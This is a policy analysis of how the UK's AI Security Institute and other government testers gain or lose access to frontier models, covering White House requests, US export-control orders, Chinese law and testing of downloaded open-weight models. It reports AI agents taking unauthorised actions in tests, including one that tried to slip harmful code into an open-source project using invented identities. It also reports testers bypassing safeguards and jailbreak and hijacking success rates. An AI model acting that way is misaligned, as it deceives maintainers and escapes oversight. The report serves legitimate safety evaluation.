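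A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies", and that it did this with every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, reports that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners.

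Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic's launch announcement had already said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

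The White House's request may not be why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that an order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, but the model came out on the first day of that month, so the White House would have had to act very early or have made its wishes known before. Another possible explanation is a pause on safety grounds. In August AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project, using invented identities to win approval. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and a human rejected the code. Ticong reports that Anthropic afterwards paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls. This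 would explain why AISI did not receive the model, but less easily why comparable American organisations did.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give AISI models before release. According to Butcher's summary, the reversal restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. If so, the restriction had also affected Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Reuters asked Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic about the report and got no immediate answer, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

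Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States on this, and he credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

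AISI therefore had permission again from mid-October, but no guarantee of receiving models. Neither Stan nor Butcher names a model that AISI then received, or says whether Anthropic belatedly handed over Mythos 5.1. The executive order remained in force, so the American government could still ask for up to 30 days with a covered model before anyone else.

### A short queue or a veto

Washington's defenders can say that the request did not shut the British out but only set an order, with American agencies testing first and allies following within weeks. Mythos 5.1 is very good at breaking into software. In Anthropic's tests it wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against parts of an outdated version of the Firefox browser. A government that learns of such a model will want to repair its own networks before more people get hold of it, and every extra tester adds a place where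 somebody could steal access. Anthropic's promise to add international partners fits this account, as does the reversal only 17 days after Politico's report.

The security argument was nearly as strong for Mythos 5, which had already managed 221 of the same 250 attempts, yet AISI was allowed to test that model even when Anthropic was otherwise restricting it to selected American organisations. The official's remark that this was the policy for every new frontier model is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished with Astra first, which is possible, though no one has said so.

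Even a short wait can amount to a refusal. If AISI waits only a week but the American review lasts until launch day, AISI gets the model after the developer has settled its safeguards.

The way the episode ended is the best evidence that this was not only a queue. If the White House had been waiting for its agencies to secure American systems, access should have returned when they finished. Reports instead attribute its return to Narayan's lobbying and a royal summit. Since good political relations restored access, a dispute could presumably end it, even one unrelated to AI, because a government that controls access can attach any condition it likes. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, suggested that Britain would get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship", though he was campaigning and no official gave that as the reason.

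The American aim may well have been as modest as officials said, but British access still turned out to depend on Washington. Anthropic apparently complied with a request from the White House, which published no rule and, as far as anyone has reported, used no legal power. AISI's agreements with the companies gave it no way to object, because they let the companies withdraw at any time, including when their home government asks. For a testing state, an informal request is in one respect worse than an export order, which at least specifies the models it covers and can be challenged in court. An informal request may come to light only if a journalist hears about it.

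### What AISI has to offer in return

Keegan McBride, who heads work on technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, described the Financial Times report as "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that its officials could therefore see a British-led international network of safety institutes, dependent on early access to American models, as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

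McBride is probably right about the direction, though his two-year limit is a guess. The October reversal also shows that the White House saw some reason to keep AISI involved, or at least little reason to fight over it.

The best reason to give AISI access is that it is good at the work. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. AISI's budget is also several times larger than CAISI's. American officials would want to know about findings such as the 19 unauthorised actions in August, because American companies were already using the same models. If AISI shares its findings with CAISI, the United States gets a second, well-staffed team at British expense. AISI also cannot fine anyone, which makes it easier to give it access. According to RUSI's analysis, developers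 are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. British ministers have since faced the choice of whether to do so. But a legal duty might have made little difference in September, when Anthropic appears to have been doing what its own government wanted.

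AISI's expertise also depends on regularly receiving frontier models to test, often with the safeguards off. If its staff missed several generations, their methods would fall behind, some of the best researchers would leave for places with better access, and the American government would have less reason to let AISI back in. Meanwhile, CAISI could grow, and developers could buy more testing from private firms, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1. Britain therefore has to use its advantage while it lasts, for instance by getting a written promise of access from the American government as well as from the companies.

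Most other states that test models have no comparable advantage. An institute with a dozen staff cannot offer OpenAI or the NSA much that they do not already have. Its government may have to bargain with access to its market or electricity instead, or accept terms like ENISA's, which provided the previous model after months of talks.

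## How US export controls can cut off foreign testers

In September 2026 the White House only asked developers to let American agencies test their models first. Three months earlier the Commerce Department had used export law, which carries criminal penalties, to require Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models. The requirement lasted 18 days. It was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and lawyers still disagree about whether the law allowed it.

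### From the statute to the licence

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the President regulate exports of technology and other items, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

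The regulations include the Commerce Control List, which describes kinds of items, such as machine tools and encryption programs, and gives each a code. Other provisions specify which destinations require a licence. The exporter applies for the licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications. A foreign institute that wants a controlled model therefore depends on the developer to apply.

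Under the US regulations, "export" covers sending an item out of the United States by any means. The regulations also control re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. If Anthropic sent a controlled model to AISI, the institute might need further US permission before passing it to another British agency.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country of most recent citizenship or permanent residence, even though nothing leaves the country. This is called a deemed export. Foreign persons include people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, as well as foreign companies and governments.

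BIS can also control an item that is not on the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for that item. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS need not publish it or invite comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before it announced a public rule.

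### The short life of entry 4E091

The control list used to include an entry for AI models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement and a presumption that officials would refuse applications. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out that open-weight models and smaller closed models were exempt.

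The rule would have restricted allies much less than this suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) included an exception for organisations headquartered in listed countries, if they stored the weights in a facility that met certain security standards. Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia were on that list, but Singapore, India and Kenya were not. AISI could probably have received a frontier model's weights without a licence, if a developer had been willing to send them. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company produced abroad with American chips, so the US government could have restricted transfers of some European models too.

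Sources disagree about what became of the rule because the government took eighteen months to carry out the rescission it had announced. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore dates the rescission to that month. But the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. GAO concluded in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that Congress should have received formal notice of the decision not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury then advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

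The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, noting that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal also removed entry 4E091. Since that date, no entry on the control list has covered model weights as such.

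The November rule mainly covers chips. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires one to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. Singapore's institute may therefore find it harder to buy hardware to run downloaded models, though it could still rent hardware from an American cloud company.

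### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version, and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Someone, reportedly at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, then told the government about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said the tester had found only a handful of minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

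At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

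Pressure to lift the order came mostly from Americans. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter arguing that the order hampered people who find and fix software flaws. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order withdrawn.

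On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that officials had reviewed the risk of diversion and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained under the original order. A third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations, but export law was no longer the reason.

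Anthropic had introduced a system for verifying users' nationality by the time Fable 5 returned, according to SC Magazine UK. This system may matter more to foreigners than the order did. In June, American customers also lost access to the models and lobbied to get it back. If the company can now exclude only foreigners, a second order could last much longer before drawing complaints in Washington.

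### What happened to AISI

AISI had access to Fable 5 at or before its launch. On 9 June its red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote that he and a colleague had found a way to bypass the safeguards within a few hours of getting access. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps with software tools. When The Stack reported the post shortly after the order, it was unclear whether AISI's finding had contributed to the order, and later accounts pointed to Amazon.

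AISI almost certainly lost access to both models on 12 June, though the evidence is indirect. The letter made no exception for allied governments, and Anthropic disabled the models for all users. The 26 June exemption did not restore AISI's access because the trusted partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), which also lists foreign safety institutes among those cut off by limits on foreign access. Anthropic could lawfully restore AISI's access from 30 June, and AISI must have had Mythos 5 at some point to produce the test results it published in August.

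CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that access to Anthropic's other models continued, so the order did not affect Mythos Preview, the April model. Export controls also do not explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, which came out two months after the order ended.

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House, and that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. That claim comes from one unnamed person, but it is consistent with what followed. Washington exempted no country and then lifted the restriction for all of them. The European Union was also affected. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order blocked that access within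 days.

The order could easily have exempted AISI, a known body whose staff the developer could list by name. The R Street Institute, a critic of the order, argues that nationality limits on an online model are unenforceable, because users can disguise their location and an American can forward the answers. That is a fair objection when the limits cover millions of customers, but it is weaker for a list of named staff. While the order lasted, the people who had broken Fable 5's safeguards in a few hours could not lawfully have checked a repair without a licence.

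### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, the regulation 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

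Section 744.22 is well suited to a quick private letter, but its target is narrow. Officials feared that military intelligence in China or Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. They could argue that a ban limited to China would not stop a Chinese agency that signed up through a front company in a friendly country. But the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a British government tester. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for their fear, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

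The statute is broader but sets a procedure. In their letter, the four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not require one. His answer may be right for section 744.22, but it does not obviously address the procedure the House members asked about.

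The bigger dispute is whether someone who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export at all. The user gets an answer but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay quotes a 2016 BIS rule, in which the bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release of technology and that potential access is not one either. According to Mayer Brown, companies still rely on BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the order came out.

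The department could reply that a model differs from ordinary cloud software because of distillation, in which somebody asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities in this way. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, with effort, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat a release.

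Rozenshtein describes what is probably the government's strongest argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives a foreigner working attack code, the answer itself may be controlled technology, and the foreigner has plainly received it. The government could then justify blocking all foreign access as a precaution by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers. This argument avoids the question of whether anybody has "released" the model.

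Lutnick's actual order named the models but, according to Mayer Brown, did not identify which controlled items they would help anyone develop or use. The precautionary argument also depends on how serious the reported weakness was, which the two sides dispute, and on why other models with similar abilities stayed on sale. A narrower order aimed at dangerous outputs, or at the weights, would have stood a much better chance in court.

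Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 fell under the regulations' exemption for widely disseminated software, an argument the Harvard essay calls plausible. But the exemption fits a closed model badly, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 without giving anybody the software.

### The bill and the lawsuit

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would largely settle the question of remote use. It would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of an item over a network as well as its export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS did not at the time regard cloud computing services as exports.

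Supporters mostly have chips in mind. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) argues that foreign adversaries rent computing power from chips they are not allowed to buy. But U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers any item under the Act's jurisdiction. It applies when someone accesses the item "through a network connection" from a different location and the Commerce Secretary decides that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A tester in London who queried a model on a server in Virginia could be covered, and so could a British tester in an office in San Francisco.

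Opponents of the June order cite the bill as evidence that the department lacked this power, since the House was unlikely to vote for a power that officials already had. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and the Senate sponsors said only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bill was with the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 and does not appear to have moved since. The November chip rule deals with remote computing by licensing the chips that go into data centres, which suggests that BIS did not want to rely solely on the theory behind Lutnick's letter.

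A court might have settled whether the order was lawful. On 23 June an American legal-technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington because its staff in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that a model's answers are informational material, which Congress has protected from sanctions under a different statute. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction.

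The government withdrew the order a week later, so the case may well be moot. No ruling on the merits has been reported. The case would have been hard to win anyway, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff instead has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

A foreign institute is in a worse position than Legion because it usually has no paid contract, and its government may not want to sue the US government in an American court. The institute therefore depends on the developer to sue, and Anthropic chose to negotiate. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. Until a judge rules on the theory, that warning will probably persuade companies to follow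 that path.

### Four things a foreign tester might do

An allied tester does not currently need a licence merely because it is testing a frontier model. This changes if BIS sends another letter or creates a new list entry.

Export controls apply most clearly when a foreign tester receives the model's weights. A developer that sends a controlled model to a server in London has exported it, whether the copy travels over the internet or on a disk. The developer would need a licence or an exception such as the one in the 2025 rule. Even the order's critics accept that weights can be controlled technology.

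**Testing on American premises** does not avoid the problem if the testers work directly with the weights. An AISI researcher who inspects a controlled model's internal activity in San Francisco is still a foreign person, so the developer would probably be making a deemed export to Britain. A lawyer could argue that weights are closer to object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover, but few developers would risk a criminal penalty on that argument. If the researcher only queries the model from a computer at the developer's office, the law is as unclear as it is for someone querying it from London. A colleague who is an American citizen or permanent resident could do the work without a deemed export, though passing controlled details on to AISI might itself be an export.

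Showing foreign testers technical documents requires a licence if the documents reveal controlled technology, even on paper, and so does revealing that technology in conversation. It is less certain how much a particular control covers. Entry 4E091 applied to the weights, so it would not have covered a description of how a company trained its model or built its safeguards. Lutnick's letter applied to "the model", which is vaguer, and a cautious company would have held back design documents as well. A summary of test scores or a published safety policy should not need a licence under either.

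Whether the controls cover querying a model through an API is disputed, for the reasons that the Harvard essay and Rozenshtein give. The dispute is sharper for a government tester than for an ordinary customer. A version without safeguards may produce working attack code, and the US government's argument about outputs is strongest for such code. Giving the tester word probabilities also looks more like a release of technology than a chat does, because the probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. An American official could therefore most easily stop the access that makes a test worth doing.

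In practice, the distinction between clear and disputed cases protects testers very little, because the developer faces the penalties and has no comparable reason to take risks for a foreign institute. When the letter arrived in June, Anthropic cut off remote users within hours, although many lawyers thought the US government had no power over those users. The government could remove the doubt by granting a named institute a licence in advance that covers all four acts. AISI would do well to request one while no order is in force.

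### Weights held in China

The Chinese government has similar powers, and in some respects wider ones. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers goods, technologies and services related to national security. Because it covers services, Chinese officials would have less trouble than American officials applying their controls to a model that foreigners use remotely. The law also applies when a Chinese company or citizen provides a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual, which resembles the American rule on deemed exports.

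Chinese authorities can impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years at a time. Under Article 12, an exporter must also apply for a licence if the authorities notify it that an unlisted item may endanger national security. This notice is similar to a US is-informed letter. If DeepSeek or Moonshot agreed to send unreleased weights to a European institute, a single notice from the commerce ministry could stop the shipment.

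China has a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, officials added technology for personalised recommendations and for interactive AI interfaces such as speech recognition. Neither addition plainly covers the weights of a general-purpose model, though officials could stretch the second to cover parts of a chatbot. A Chinese company needs preliminary approval before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreigner over restricted technology, so a foreign testing institute might be unable even to discuss terms without Beijing's consent.

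Chinese developers have so far published many of their strongest models, which suggests that the authorities have tolerated it. The Next Web mentions that Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model, remained freely available in June 2026 while Fable 5 was switched off. If Beijing changed its policy, it could bar developers from releasing later models abroad and from helping foreign testers, but it could not recall weights that people abroad had already downloaded.

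## What can be tested without the developer's consent

A government can test a foreign model without the developer's consent by downloading published weights or buying ordinary API access. Many of the strongest Chinese models can be downloaded because their developers have published the weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with American developers, but it downloaded the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

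### Running a downloaded model

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. Because CAISI never used Z.ai's own service, the company could not see the questions, limit their number or change the model during testing.

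Testers who have a model's weights can do most of what testers of closed models have to ask the developer for. They can see the model's raw reasoning and word probabilities, examine its internal activity, and train it further to remove its refusals. The licence is rarely an obstacle. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter the model. Some licences are narrower, such as Meta's licence for Llama 4, which withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there.

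The weights do not show what the developer trained the model on or how its staff use it. They also reveal little about the app most people use, which may have filters that the downloaded model lacks. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

A tester working without the developer can also get the set-up badly wrong. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, in which a model has to write code that exploits each of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor's score. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a news report by 日本時事新聞, explains that the model never submitted its code to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings for how its software handled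 the model's reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34.

Z.ai had published a score of about 8.70, so the second result was probably close to the truth. If the institute had trusted the first, it would have told its government that a dangerous model was nearly harmless. The developer's engineers might have spotted the mistake in an afternoon. But the corrected run cost an estimated $679 in usage fees and took about 74 hours, which even a very small institute could manage.

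### CAISI's results and what critics can say about them

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work than those built on the American models.

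Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. The model scored 40 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, but came within a point of GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge. CAISI also measured political censorship and found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

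These evaluations are politically charged. Lutnick presented the first as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its tasks, according to NIST's page of that name, include helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A Chinese developer could reasonably ask whether the center would publish a result that embarrassed American companies.

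In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on agents built on GLM-5.2. CAISI appears to report its results honestly, but its choice of what to compare deserves more suspicion.

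In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI turned off the filters around the American models when it measured ability and turned them on when it measured safeguards. Both choices helped the American models score better, while GLM-5.2 had no added filters in either test. Each choice makes sense, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it without filters. But the safeguards test compares American models with their filters to a Chinese model without any, and readers could easily mistake it for an assessment of Z.ai's online service.

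CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although removing them is one of the main things a tester can do with a model's weights. This probably made little difference to the cyber results, because the model never refused to write attack code in CAISI's test of agents. It may matter more in biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some questions and a criminal could remove those refusals to see how the model would answer.

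Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Department in August 2026 to criticise its "refusal to publish findings on PRC AI content manipulation" (Khanna, 2026). He cited press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 lack the censorship tests of the previous year. A foreign government that relies on CAISI's reports therefore gets only what Washington chooses to release, but it can download the same weights and run the missing tests itself.

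### How testers measure the lag

Governments want to know how far open models are behind closed ones so they can estimate how long they have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI measures the gap by giving open and closed models the same tasks, finding the closed model that performed about as well as the open one, and counting the months between their release dates.

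AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI then ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it also used for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. AISI's headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, but AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

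CAISI uses a statistical model from educational testing. It treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts the abilities into points, and an extra 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a certain task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

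By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was only about two months behind. The model scored 90 percent on a public set of science questions, and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate, although nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench.

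The British and American results for GLM-5.2 agree well. CAISI also found its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, but rated its overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A single figure for "the lag" doesn't show such differences between subjects.

It is less certain that the gap is closing. The older figure of six to ten months comes from AISI's internal tests, and the newer one is based on only two models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag. It also warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

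GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview four months later. The Japanese institute's corrected ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 was 52 percent of the available points. CAISI had measured 57 percent for Mythos Preview, though with a different set-up. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, put the two models in the same class and report that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product.

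A government without agreements with developers can test the open model but may struggle to measure how far it lags behind closed American models. CAISI tested the American models in versions without filters, which only the developers can provide. If a tester has to use the public versions, refusals may lower the closed models' scores and make the open model look closer to them than it is.

### Buying access like any other customer

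The public API is the only way to test a closed model without a special agreement. A government can use it to check how the released product responds to the country's citizens, for example whether it gives dangerous advice in the local language. The government can't use the API to test unreleased or unfiltered versions, or to see how the developer uses the model internally. The company may also update the model between tests or recognise the government's account.

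Developers' terms of service forbid much of what a safety tester would want to do. OpenAI prohibits bypassing its protective measures, and Anthropic requires permission for jailbreaking. Neither company offers its service in China, so a Chinese institute would probably break the terms just by opening an account. The usual penalty is losing the account, which can end a test early.

Breaking a developer's terms of use is probably not a crime in the United States. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to use a computer system does not violate the federal hacking law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Returning under a false name after the developer has closed the account is riskier, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that a firm broke that law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after being told to stop. The law exempts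 authorised investigations by American police and intelligence agencies, but not by foreign ones. In Britain the Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes knowingly unauthorised access to programs or data, but it is unclear whether that covers a paying customer who tricks a model into giving an answer the developer wanted to withhold.

A foreign institute might also lose some of its protection from lawsuits. Ofcom was immune in the 4chan case because it had acted as a regulator. An institute that buys API access is acting as a customer, so the commercial-activity exception to immunity could well apply if the developer sued it for breach of contract. The developer seems unlikely to sue an allied government over a few thousand jailbreaks, but a cautious institute would ask for permission first, and would then need the developer's consent after all.

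### The days before the weights come out

Some Chinese developers offer a model online before they publish its weights, which gives foreign testers a short time to test it before the weights are released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In "The Last Ones", a multi-step cyberattack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of the model's "hosting setup", and did not say whether Moonshot helped.

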